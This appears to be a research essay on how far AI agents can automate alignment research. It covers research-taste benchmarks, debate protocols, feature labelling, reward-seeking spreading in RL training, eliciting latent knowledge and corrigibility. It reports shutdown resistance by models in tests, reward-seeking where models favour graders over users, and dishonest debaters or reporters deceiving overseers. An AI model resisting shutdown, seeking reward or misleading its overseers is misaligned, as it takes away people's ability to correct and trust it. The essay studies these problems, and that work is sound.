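Being good at other work doesn't seem to help models much at judging research ideas. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, but both scored close to chance on TASTE. Random guessing on 92 pairs gives a score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so even the lowest score, 41%, doesn't show that a model judges worse than chance.

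### Is it a fair test?

Both the researchers and the models reviewed the proposals only briefly. Each researcher spent 90 minutes alone on 15 proposals and another hour discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models used at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer and couldn't search the web. Funders would want a more thorough review before paying for a four-month project, and it's hard to guess whether people's or models' judgments would improve more with one.

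The people also talked to each other, while the models answered alone. The researchers replied that a good reasoning model should benefit at least as much from thinking time as from a staged discussion, which is why they varied the thinking time. That is reasonable, though only Fable improved with more thinking in both versions of the test. The researchers conceded that it would be more precise to call the models worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. An obvious follow-up would be to let several models argue before they answer.

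A more basic objection is that the test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. Experts had expected the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts, and a model that predicted otherwise would have scored lower on a test like this one. Baig and colleagues accept that their measure is a stand-in, but argue that only people can judge the tasks that are hardest to verify, so the best they can do is find cases where people agree. They add, correctly, that a model which predicts experts' opinions well could replace some of the feedback researchers now give each other. That would be useful, but the model would also reproduce the experts' mistakes.

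For deep research, the choice of proposals matters even more than the choice of judges. The researcher whose scores the benchmark uses gave a 5 to only two of the 50 proposals, and a 1 or a 2 to half of them. The filtering also favoured proposals that resembled the existing human ones, which made them better in the researchers' opinion but less novel. The raters probably never saw an idea that would reorganize the field. TASTE mostly tests whether a model can tell decent projects from poor ones, and a model could do very well on it without being able to recognize a new idea as deep as the definition of open sets.

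Companies could try to train models for tests like this, but a higher score might not mean better judgement. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier ratings, the models often just learned which techniques particular researchers liked. One of the researchers also doubted that training on one hard-to-verify benchmark carries over easily to others, because models would probably be much stronger already if it did.

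### Other ways to score judgement

Ideas from published papers can be scored by citations instead of by a panel of judges. In 2025, one team collected 38 papers from early 2024 about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations. The team then showed Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 the core ideas of the papers, without the results, two at a time, and asked which was more promising. The rankings built from these choices hardly matched the citation ranking, even when the team told the models that only citations mattered. For 25 of the papers, the team also tried fuller summaries of the methods, which made little difference.

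Ideas that many people can reuse quickly get more citations, so citation counts are a reasonable way to judge training methods but a worse guide to safety research. A paper showing that a popular honesty test measures the wrong thing might get few citations because people go on using the test. The team also left out papers with fewer than 20 citations, so the models never had to identify ideas that few people built on.

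#### Spotting a flawed experiment

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the narrower skill of judging whether a planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. It uses 1,099 research proposals, made by removing the results from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Based on reviewers' soundness scores, 641 proposals were labelled sound and 458 unsound. Typical flaws include comparing a method with the wrong baseline or letting test data leak into training.

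Ho and colleagues found that twelve models approved unsound research proposals 74.0% of the time on average. When the models were told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, that rate fell to 19.9%, but the share of sound proposals they recognized also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%. GPT-5.4, which had done best with the ordinary instructions, rejected every sound proposal under the strict ones.

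A model with these averages would be a poor filter. Before filtering, 42% of the proposals are unsound. With the ordinary instructions, the model would approve about 927 proposals, 37% of them unsound. With the strict instructions, that share would fall to 28%, but the model would also reject 409 of the 641 sound proposals.

The reviewers had an advantage because they had read the full papers, and some flaws may have been visible only in the results. So Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The newest models tested were from early 2026, and later ones may approve fewer unsound proposals. But even a perfect score would not show that a model can judge importance, because a sound experiment may not be worth doing.

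#### Guessing what a paper did next

Another test used four recent alignment papers. The model saw a paper's main finding and had up to 64 attempts to guess the paper's other experiments. Planning such experiments takes judgement, because a good researcher anticipates mundane explanations that might account for an exciting result and designs experiments to rule them out.

The results depended more on the paper than on the model. Together, seven models guessed all eight hidden findings of one paper but only two of the seven in another. Claude Fable 5 did no better than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any of the four papers. In the hardest paper, five of the seven hidden findings involved the same technique, and revealing the first of these as a hint hardly helped the models find the rest.

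Readers argued about whether the models might have memorized the papers, but both sides eventually agreed that memorization probably hadn't affected the results. The first version of the results listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as having memorized one paper, but a critic pointed out that the model had come out two months before that paper. The check had been to ask models whether they recognized the text, and a weak model may say yes when it doesn't. In a second check, models had to name a paper's authors from its title. None could name any of the disputed paper's six authors. Three models named four of another paper's five authors, but they could have guessed, because that team had already written a famous paper on a related subject. The critic would have preferred to ask what the models remembered of each paper's content.

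The critic worried more about the small number of papers and about how often researchers could reasonably have gone in several directions. A model that suggests a better experiment than the one in the paper gets no credit for it.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar on a much larger scale. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only literature up to 2025, and the researchers compared these with what people in the same four fields published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities, both in the ideas they proposed and in the papers they cited. This test doesn't depend on four papers, but a model still scores well by predicting what people will do. A truly new concept would score badly unless somebody else published the same one that year.

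### Trying many ideas instead of choosing well

Judgement may matter less for agents than for people, as Wen and colleagues suggested. Human researchers need taste because a bad choice can waste a year. If an agent can test an idea in half an hour, it can be wrong most of the time and still make progress. The August experiments fit this idea, since starting from human proposals made no difference to the agents' results.

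An agent that picks worse ideas than an expert can still be more likely to find one that works, if it can test many more of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert's ideas work 20% of the time and the expert can test five. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If an agent's ideas work only 2% of the time but it can test 150 of them, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. It helps if the ideas are varied, because 150 versions of one bad idea would probably all fail.

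OpenAI's mathematics release worked in much the same way. The model failed on most of its problems, but the failures did little harm because Lean or a human expert could reject them.

All of this assumes that someone can tell which idea worked. Suppose the same 150 ideas include three good ones, and the only way to find them is to ask a judge as lenient as the average model in SoundnessBench. The judge would approve nearly all of the good ideas, but also about 109 of the 147 bad ones. Anyone who picked an approved idea at random would have a 2.5% chance of getting a good one, compared with 2% without the judge. The strict version of the judge would approve about 30 ideas, one of them good. Generating ten times as many ideas would not change these odds, because there would be ten times as many bad ideas as well as good ones.

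Picking the judge's favourite idea could work worse than picking a random approved one. Models in TASTE overrated proposals that answered the question directly, so a search through thousands of proposals would favour the most direct answers, whatever their other merits. Benchmarks have the same weakness. It showed up in the teams scored on a single jailbreak test, but there researchers could at least see the failure when they ran other tests.

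frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, accepts this limit, but hopes that people will have more time to decide which numbers are worth improving once agents take over the tasks with a score.

Agents could also run a quick pilot of every proposal, so that people judge results instead of plans. How much this would help depends on why researchers disagree. In the discussions recorded in TASTE, about 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and a pilot could settle many of those. Another 21% were about how important, feasible or novel a project was, or how to weigh these against each other. Running the project would show whether it was feasible, but not whether the result mattered.

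## Alignment problems whose goal can already be stated

Agents need less of this judgement when someone has already written down what a solution has to do. Sycophancy and the other benchmarked failures were problems of this kind. Others include proving theorems, labelling millions of model components, and finding equations for how training changes a model's behaviour. The value of agents' work on these problems depends on how good the written goal is.

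### A debate that a weak judge can referee

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018. In theory, if the judge is an efficient computer program and both sides play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. But the honest side might need more steps than any real system could carry out.

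*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols that avoid this. Its main result is about a long calculation with T steps, each of which can include a yes-or-no question to a person. People don't all answer alike, so each question has a probability of getting a yes.

The theorem needs two conditions. The calculation must give the right answer at least two-thirds of the time. It must also be fairly insensitive to human error: if the probabilities of the human answers change slightly, the probability of the final answer may change by at most K times as much, for some fixed number K. There is then a debate with these properties:

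- The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, which is little more than running the calculation directly.
- The number of human judgements doesn't depend on T.
- The honest debater wins clearly more than half the time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

At each step, one debater, Alice, gives the probability that a person would answer yes to a question. The other, Bob, accepts or challenges that probability. If he accepts, the protocol draws an answer at random with that probability and moves to the next step. If he challenges, the judge puts the question to people repeatedly to see whether Alice was right, and the debate ends. If Bob never challenges, the last answer stands.

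Few human judgements are enough because only one question ever reaches the judge. Suppose the judge has to measure a probability to within 10 percentage points and may be wrong one time in ten. By a standard bound, the judge needs about 150 human answers to that question, whether the calculation has a thousand steps or a million. Alice has to be right at every step, so she needs about 500 answers per step for a thousand steps and about 840 per step for a million. This slow increase is the log T in the theorem. In practice, she would have to get those answers from her own model of human judgement, because the method is meant to avoid asking people that many questions.

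### What Lean can check about debate

In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) announced that he had formalized the theorem in Lean. The project's page, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, describes the result as a proof that the main protocol is correct. The work is tiny compared with the Fermat project. Irving called the theorem "fairly simple" and formalizing it a fun exercise, and noted that this set up the basic definitions for later results.

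The formal statement needs more checking than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, though, because it contains its own definitions, such as what a debater is and what counts as a step. Some of the groundwork for further results was also missing when lunatic at large wrote in *lunatic at large's shortform* that game theory was almost completely absent from Mathlib. In the same post, they urged people to start formalizing alignment theory's questions so that AI systems could work on the proofs.

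Lean can confirm that the honest side wins if the conditions hold, but not that they hold for real models and real people. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a developer would still have to show that training has made the model good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest after release, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. The human answers must also reward correct arguments reliably enough. Asking 150 people gives a more precise estimate of what people think counts as a lie, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

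Debate also needs an honest debater. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and instead studies protocols in which a single AI system has to convince a verifier. The 2024 theorem does not require equal ability, since the honest debater can beat a far more powerful opponent as long as it can run the calculation. The objection about truthfulness is harder to answer. The theorem guarantees that honesty is a winning strategy, but training might not find that strategy, and two copies of one model might share an error that neither would challenge.

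Practical work has had related problems. Africa describes Google DeepMind's research on debate as slow even with a very strong team, partly because the juries' judgements were too closely correlated. Training models to debate is also hard because a model gets one unreliable reward at the end of a long exchange.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The honest debater in the 2024 theorem can run the whole calculation. Suppose instead that a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with 100 claims that must all be true for the argument to work. One of them is false, but neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, the honest debater loses because they have to point to the flaw and can't. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it came up without prompting in debate experiments in 2020.

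*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with it by giving the two sides different roles. The prover breaks the conclusion into claims, and the estimator only has to give a probability for each. The prover then chooses a claim whose estimate it argues is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

In the example, the estimator can give every claim a probability of 99%. A prover who doesn't know which claim is false will struggle to show that any of these estimates is wrong. Yet if we treat the claims as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the estimator has cast serious doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw.

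In the same example, if the estimates were 99.9%, the conclusion would have a 90% chance of being true, so the verdict depends on less than one percentage point per claim. An honest prover with a sound argument of this shape could easily lose. To be useful, the protocol therefore needs arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the claims' probabilities don't change the conclusion much. Without stability, the protocol is still safe because an honest estimator can defeat a false argument, but it may reject a true one.

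No theorem can establish whether the arguments in a real safety assessment are stable. Many probably aren't, because a claim that a system is safe often requires many things to be true at once. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could succeed with an obfuscated argument. Researchers could use it to test how well the new protocol works in practice.

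Debate could also work as intended and still do harm. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who stick to their task may reveal information they shouldn't. For example, a debater arguing truthfully that a program is insecure might explain how to break in. The judge would reach the right verdict, but anyone who read the transcript would learn how to attack the program.

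Proving theorems about debate is limited by execution, so agents should be good at it. Finding out whether debate would keep a particular model honest takes experiments and judgement as well as proofs.

### A conjecture about explanations

The best-known open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 came from mathematics, physics and computer science, not from alignment researchers. But one of them, the Unique Games Conjecture, belongs to complexity theory, the same field as the debate theorems. In March 2026 Africa tentatively estimated that automation of well-defined theoretical work might lag six to twelve months behind automation of experiments. Given that autumn's results in mathematics, the lag no longer looks like much of an obstacle. Agents can probably settle many questions in alignment theory once someone has stated them well.

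The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, published such a statement in 2025. ARC wants to explain surprising behaviour in neural networks, but its conjecture is about something simpler, a reversible circuit, which scrambles a string of bits in a way that you can undo. For a circuit that works on 3n bits, the question is whether any input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

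A random circuit almost certainly has at least one input of this kind that gives such an output. If n is 5, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these inputs, each with about a 1 in 32 chance of giving such an output, so we would expect about 32 of them to do it. The chance that none do is less than one in ten trillion. If a circuit has no such input, it presumably has some structure that explains why.

ARC conjectured that a fast program could always check an explanation of this kind by reading the circuit and a reasonably short piece of advice. Every circuit with no hits would have some advice that makes the program accept, while 99% of random circuits would have none.

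An agent could work on this like any other open problem, and Lean could check the answer. A proof would support ARC's hope that very surprising behaviour always has an explanation people can verify. A refutation would show that the hope fails even in this simple setting, or that ARC needs a better statement of it. Neither result would settle whether the hope holds for trained neural networks, which are not reversible circuits and whose interesting behaviours are much harder to define than a row of zeros.

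### Labelling millions of features

Interpretability researchers study the insides of real models to explain them, and they have a lot of routine work to hand over to agents. A language model passes long lists of numbers from layer to layer. Each position in these lists is called a neuron, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. So researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a combination of *features*, only a few of which are active at any time.

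In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it enough, the model's responses described it as the bridge. Labeling all 34 million at one minute each would take one person about 280 working years.

Africa lists training a sparse autoencoder with given settings as a task that AI was already automating in March 2026. He considers working out what a feature represents to be more open-ended. Agents can do that too, but only if there is a way to tell a good label for the feature from a bad one.

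In 2023, OpenAI proposed a way to score explanations of neurons and had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages that showed how active the neuron was on each word, and wrote a short explanation. It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other passages. The score was higher the closer the predictions were to the real activity, up to 1 for a perfect match. Only a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

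A score like this makes labelling look execution-limited, because an agent could keep writing labels, scoring them and revising them. But a label can score well without being a good explanation. Suppose a feature responds to every landmark in San Francisco, but the test passages mention only the Golden Gate Bridge. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" would then get a perfect score even though it is too narrow. An agent could also predict a feature's activity well, and so raise its score, by listing every word the feature responds to, but that list would explain very little.

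Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations more strictly and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. They also changed the neurons' activity to see whether the model behaved as the explanations implied it should, and found little or no evidence that it did. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The labels for the resulting features often scored about as well as those for trained models. A good score is therefore poor evidence that a feature plays a part in anything the model has learned to do.

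Another way to judge features is to test whether they help with a practical task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried this in 2025 with detectors for harmful requests. A detector built on sparse-autoencoder features did worse than a simpler one that read the model's internal activity directly, and the team made sparse-autoencoder research a lower priority.

It is reasonable to judge an explanation by prediction, effect on behaviour and practical use, but researchers disagree about how much weight each deserves, which makes the problem specification-limited. Agents can improve any one of these measures, but doing so may not improve the other two. In the experiments on jailbreaks and prompt injection, agents that worked towards a single benchmark made little progress on the others. Scoring labels on all three measures would make the scores much harder to game.

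Average accuracy over millions of labels is also the wrong measure for safety. If 99% of 34 million labels were right, 340,000 would still be wrong, and the label of a feature that matters for deception could easily be among them. A developer would care far more about the labels of such features than about the average, but would have to know which features they are. Identifying them raises the question of what it means for a model to know something it doesn't reveal, and nobody has a good definition of that.

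### How traits spread during training

Reinforcement learning makes answers that earn high rewards more likely, along with other habits that tend to occur in those answers. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) compare this to the way a bird's long tail can spread along with the traits that actually help the bird have descendants. They arrived at the same equation that George Price published in 1970 for evolution by natural selection.

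Each answer gets a trait score s, for example 1 if it contains flattery and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score over everything the model might write, weighted by probability. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor ω. The change in the trait level is then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance Cov(ω, s) is positive when training favours answers that have the trait. The other term, an average, covers cases where the same answer gets a different score after the update. This term is zero for any trait a reader can see in the text, such as flattery, because the trait doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote the answer.

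Suppose 40% of a model's answers contain flattery, and a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.15 on average and of the rest by 0.9. The flattering share rises to 0.4 × 1.15 = 0.46. The increase, 0.46 − 0.4 = 0.06, equals the covariance between flattery and the multiplier. A reward for correctness alone could cause this if the flattering answers were correct a little more often.

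Soubki and colleagues tried this on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers, whether or not it followed the hint. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Presumably copying the hint had earned more reward than the weak model's own arithmetic. The equation closely accounted for the change.

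The equation follows from the definitions, so only sampling error could make the estimate wrong. A proof assistant could easily check the derivation. But calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the update, so the equation explains a change that has already happened. A developer would want to know before an expensive training run which traits are likely to spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses more of that problem. Teun van der Weij and six colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published it on 3 December. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They hope that people can use these measurements to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and that developers can then change whatever makes misaligned traits spread.

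The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it predicts its grader will reward, regardless of what the user intended. To see why variety might matter, suppose 1,000 training steps are spread over ten environments. A skill that works in only one of them gets about 100 steps of practice, while a habit that works in all of them can get 1,000. With 1,000 environments, each local skill gets a single step, but the general habit still gets 1,000.

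An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. Even if a model is very unlikely to think about reward at the start, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking take over. The lower that starting probability, the more varied the training must be, and the relationship is roughly a power law.

This prediction is clear and experiments can test it, but they could confirm it without detecting reward-seeking. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, one reader considered defining reward-seeking as whatever generalizes across environments, then rejected the idea because arithmetic generalizes too. A training run could confirm the prediction about general strategies by producing a model that is just better at arithmetic.

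Researchers therefore need a separate test for reward-seeking. Apollo and OpenAI published one in July 2026. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then checked which each version followed. Versions from later in the reinforcement learning run sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it.

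One course project on one model can't refute the framework, which describes when such traits should spread and doesn't require them to spread every time. But the two results are a good test of its usefulness. If measurements of the training pressures could explain why o3 changed and Olmo didn't, that would be much stronger evidence for the framework than another case where the equation fits.

#### Choosing which traits to count

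People also have to decide which traits to score. The Price equation doesn't help with this choice, because it works equally well for flattery, reward-seeking or the number of commas. Betley (2026) worries, in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, that researchers describe language models in a poor vocabulary and that this holds alignment science back. He suggests describing models in terms of "cognitive patterns", computations inside a model that influence what it does, because training strengthens or weakens these. If he is right, some of today's trait scores may be measuring the wrong things, even if they measure them very accurately.

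Traits measured inside the model raise a further difficulty, because training can change which direction in the model's internal activity represents a trait. If a researcher scores flattery by measuring one direction, the score could fall after training even though the model flatters as much as before. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by training only the layers after the one they measured, so the representation couldn't change. That works for testing an equation, but ordinary training changes every layer, so someone has to decide what counts as the same trait before and after training.

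### Checking the goal as well as the result

Some of the measures that would help most don't exist yet. AISI also asks for a benchmark of how well reward models, which score other models' answers, judge research advice. The benchmark's developers would have to show that scores don't simply rise as models get better at checkable tasks. Otherwise, a high score might only mean that the model was newer. But the benchmark would also need correct answers, and the safety researchers who scored proposals for TASTE agreed with each other only about half the time.

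Each of these problems gives agents a definite goal, which they may reach quickly. The remaining risk is that the written goal doesn't match the real one, and more work towards the written goal won't reduce that risk. Developers could have some agents look for mismatches, such as models that break the assumptions of a debate theorem, or labels that score well but mislead. People could check the results of those searches too, at least for the kinds of mismatch they already know how to recognize.

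## Alignment problems whose central terms lack an agreed definition

Alignment researchers want models to report what they know, accept correction and use concepts that people can understand. These goals are easy to state informally, but no one has defined any of them in a way that most researchers would accept. Attempts to define them have failed at different points, and where they failed affects how much agents could help.

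### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting a model to tell people what it knows when they can't see it themselves. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes a possible plan and predicts what a camera in the vault will show. The AI then looks for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that protects the diamond and one that swaps it for a convincing fake can look equally good.

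To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to take the swap into account. The researchers therefore want to add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions like "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it on videos where people are sure of the answer, and hope its answers stay honest when people aren't sure.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and reports what it indicates. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. If the video shows a burglar leaving with the diamond, both report that it is gone. If someone swaps it for a perfect fake, only the direct translator reports that it is gone. The training data contains no correctly labelled examples of perfect fakes,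 because the people labelling it would have had to spot them.

More data of the same kind doesn't help, because both reporters would get every answer right whether there were 10,000 correctly labelled videos or a million. If fakes had fooled the labellers in 1% of the 10,000, the direct translator would be marked wrong on 100 videos and the human simulator on none, so training would favour the human simulator. A benchmark that relies on the same people's answers has the same fault, however many agents work on it.

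Nobody can write down a general rule for which of the predictor's calculations count as its knowledge of the diamond. The difficulty doesn't come from the word "diamond", because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, people know what it means for a diamond to be in a room.

### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a situation where that training would produce a dishonest reporter. A single plausible counterexample defeats the proposal, because they want a method that still works when models are far more capable than people.

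One proposal is to have a person secretly tamper with the camera and then label the video correctly for training. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses and the person exploits one of them. A reporter that simulates an observer who thinks of only a few others will give the wrong answer. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 would pass the training and still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands.

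AI assistants could teach people more physics. However, the predictor might gain its knowledge through ordinary training with far fewer resources than any scientific process would need to teach people the same things. People would then never catch up using a reasonable amount of resources. People could also adopt the most accurate model of the world that a computer can find, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

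Another approach is to penalize complexity, since the human simulator has to contain a model of human beliefs and so might be more complicated than the direct translator. But the translator gets more complicated as the predictor grows, while the model of human beliefs stays the same size, so for a big enough predictor the penalty would favour the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters for varied answers, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. A dishonest reporter could get round this by choosing at random between different stories that fit the video.

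### From honest answers to explanations

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving the problem or towards understanding why it is hard. They made the difficulty much clearer, but there is still no accepted solution. In 2026 Anthropic named the problem as an example of work that is hard to supervise, unlike the failures its agents worked on, which have public benchmarks.

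*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under several standards of oversight, telling it which one applies, and then asking it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. This may well make models more honest in practice. But the old counterexample still seems to apply, because a model could learn to simulate better and better evaluators without ever reporting anything that none of them could have discovered.

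ARC turned to a related question, which *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes: how to tell whether a model predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond is there or because of tampering. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of ARC's researchers "can't even begin to articulate" how this would work, and writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly set it aside while it studies why models perform well at all.

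ARC set out a more concrete goal for that work in *Competing with sampling* (2025). The goal is to predict a network's average behaviour by analysing its weights, and to do this more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. ARC's researchers call an estimate "mechanistic" if it doesn't rely on the assumption that unseen cases resemble those already seen.

An ARC researcher admits that they still don't have a clear definition of "mechanistic", though they use the word all the time. This example contrasts a mechanistic estimate with ordinary sampling. Suppose we want to know what share of the numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. We test 100 at random and find that 60 do. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A mechanistic estimate starts from 50%, because we have no reason to expect more even than odd, and changes only for the 100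 numbers we tested, so it stays at almost exactly 50%, which is very close to the truth.

Agents can work on this goal because people can measure an estimate's accuracy and the computing power it takes. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked what it would mean to explain a chess program. The reply was that a good explanation should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computing power than playing the games would. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

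In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He says language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work, but warns that conceptual research by AI may remain "slop". So ARC has turned part of the original problem into one that agents can work on. Nobody has yet stated precisely how to get from a good estimate of a network's behaviour to knowing whether the diamond in ARC's thought experiment is really there.

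### An AI that accepts correction

An AI is *corrigible* if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. Nate Soares and three colleagues introduced the idea in the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), they wanted such an AI to tolerate or help with attempts to change it or turn it off, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it develops.

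To make this precise, Soares and colleagues studied an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted it to:

- shut down when someone presses the button;
- not prevent anyone from pressing it;
- not press it or cause anyone else to;
- make sure that any new agents it builds obey the button too;
- otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

Writing a goal that does all this is hard. If an agent expects 100 points for carrying on and none for shutting down, it has a reason to disable the shutdown button. If shutting down earns 200 points, it has a reason to press the button itself.

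The 2015 paper examined a remedy called utility indifference, which compensates the agent for shutting down. In the example, shutting down would earn 100 points, the same as carrying on. The agent then has no reason to try to influence whether the button is pressed, but it also plans as if nobody will ever press it. If keeping the button working would lose it one point, the agent will let the button break. If it would score slightly higher by building a helper that ignores the button, it will do so. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown that any of the proposals they considered met all their requirements.

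Later proposals avoid some of these problems. In the off-switch game of 2017, an agent accepts shutdown because it wants what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that this works only if the agent is already trying to do what the person wants, and getting it to do so is itself a hard problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests an agent that compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, so it won't give anything up to stay on longer. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that this can make the agent less capable, and that the agent acts as if even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command were a certainty. The paper's own method works with any goal. It meets four of the five requirements, and an extension deals with new agents.

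However, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a broad class of situations, including ones where the agent can rewrite its own rewards. The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, because they formalize the requirements differently. But a proof that an agent is corrigible is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

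Researchers also disagree about the requirements. Thorstad drops the 2015 rule against an agent causing its own shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to switch it off. An agent that did this would fail the 2015 test but pass Thorstad's.

#### What a shutdown test measures

Shutting down on request is the easiest part to measure. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

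It is less clear what these numbers mean. Thorstad reports that when Google DeepMind researchers told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Some of the models may have been confused about which instruction mattered more.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) makes such tests much easier to produce by adding shutdown requests to recordings of agents at work. Developers could use agents to improve a model's score on thousands of these tests. But a model that always shuts down on request could still persuade its operator not to make one, so even a perfect score would leave most of the 2015 definition untested.

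### Matching a machine's concepts to ours

The direct translator in the diamond example needs a way to match the predictor's concepts to human ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when such a match is possible. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about everything they can observe but may use different concepts, and ask what would guarantee that Alice can translate her concepts into Bob's.

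Their answer relies on what they call a *natural latent*. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* gives the example of a die with an unknown bias, rolled 2,000 times. Once we know the bias, the first 1,000 rolls tell us nothing more about the second 1,000, and we can estimate the bias quite accurately from either half alone. A natural latent is a quantity that meets both conditions, at least approximately.

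Suppose Alice and Bob each have a concept like this. Bob can work his out from either half of the rolls, so it must be information that the two halves share. But once we know the value of Alice's concept, the halves share no further information, so her concept must already contain Bob's. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two concepts carry the same information about the rolls, and each agent can translate the other's.

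This is a precise definition of one kind of concept that different minds could share. Researchers would still need experiments to find out whether "diamond" or "deception" is such a concept in a trained network, and whether a model and a person will make the same predictions.

The definition has also changed as people worked with it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call their earlier paper on the subject "mediocre". That paper used *stochastic* latents, which may include randomness, and these gave weaker guarantees about translation. They knew that *deterministic* latents, which the observations determine completely, gave a cleaner theory, but worried that it would apply to fewer real cases. Then they thought they had proved that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof, and nobody could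 repair it.

### What models have contributed so far

One of Lorell's collaborators wrote in *AI for agent foundations etc* in March 2026 that language models were good at finding known facts but "almost always useless" for anything novel. Lorell (2026) announced a new proof of the lost theorem in *Redux* on 11 August. He had spent about a month trying different ways of using language models to write the proof in Lean.

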